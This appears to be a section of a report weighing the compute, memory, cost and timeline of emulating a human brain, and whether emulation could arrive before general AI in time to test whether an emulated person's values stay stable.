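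Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates are closer to the memo's figure for memory than to its starting figure for computation. For a mouse, they allow 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Applied to 86 billion human neurons, this gives at most 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a fortieth of the memo's starting figure. The gap seems to arise because the starting figure assumes that every synapse is updated constantly. The memo's later estimate, which leaves out the unnecessary updates, is much closer. The memory comes to between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes, roughly in line with the 2.7 petabytes the memo's model needs before it adds learning. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider memory and the links between chips the main hardware limits for mammal brains.

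Actual simulations have been much slower. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, using brain scans to estimate how regions connect. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Emulating a brain in real time on the memo's hardware would take much more efficient software than anyone has demonstrated at that scale. Newer chips will help. Some already have 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 could hold the full 3.5 petabytes, but each would presumably cost more to rent.

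At $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one emulation in real time would cost between $175 million and $700 million a year. According to the memo, an emulation might run at up to five times human speed on the same chips. At that speed, a ten-year test of Alice's values would take two years and cost between $350 million and $1.4 billion for each copy.

### Would emulation arrive in time?

Schons expects emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s, with wide error bars. That fits the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades. The institute also thinks researchers could emulate a whole zebrafish or fruit fly brain in three to eight years. The memo's author broadly agrees with Schons but thinks his estimate seems to refer to a generic human brain whose synapses don't keep changing with learning. It could take considerably longer to emulate Alice in particular and have the emulation keep learning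 as she would have.

The memo also forecasts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The shorter estimate gives a date between 2031 and 2036, more than a decade before Schons's date. Someone who expects such AI only around the middle of the century could reasonably hope for emulation at about the same time. Forecasts of both are too uncertain to settle the order, but emulation would come first only if it progressed faster than expected or AI progressed more slowly.

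One main reason to expect faster progress is that the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could make a big difference. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI investment would bring emulation meaningfully closer but is unlikely before advanced AI arrives. More funding also couldn't shorten the month or so that neurons in a dish need to mature.

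The other reason is that AI could do much of the research. AI has already made tracing neurons far quicker, and a more capable system could design experiments and write better simulations. The memo estimates that emulation would still take at least six months after artificial general intelligence arrives, and more realistically over a year. This is because researchers would have to learn how synapses change, test the method on mice and then scan a person. The six-month figure assumes about $10 billion of equipment and no serious mistakes.

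Even that schedule leaves little time to find out whether a person's values last. Testing could start only after the scan, and at five times human speed, a year of testing would cover five years of the emulation's life. Anyone who needed the emulation sooner would have to rely on a shorter test, which might miss a slow change in its values.
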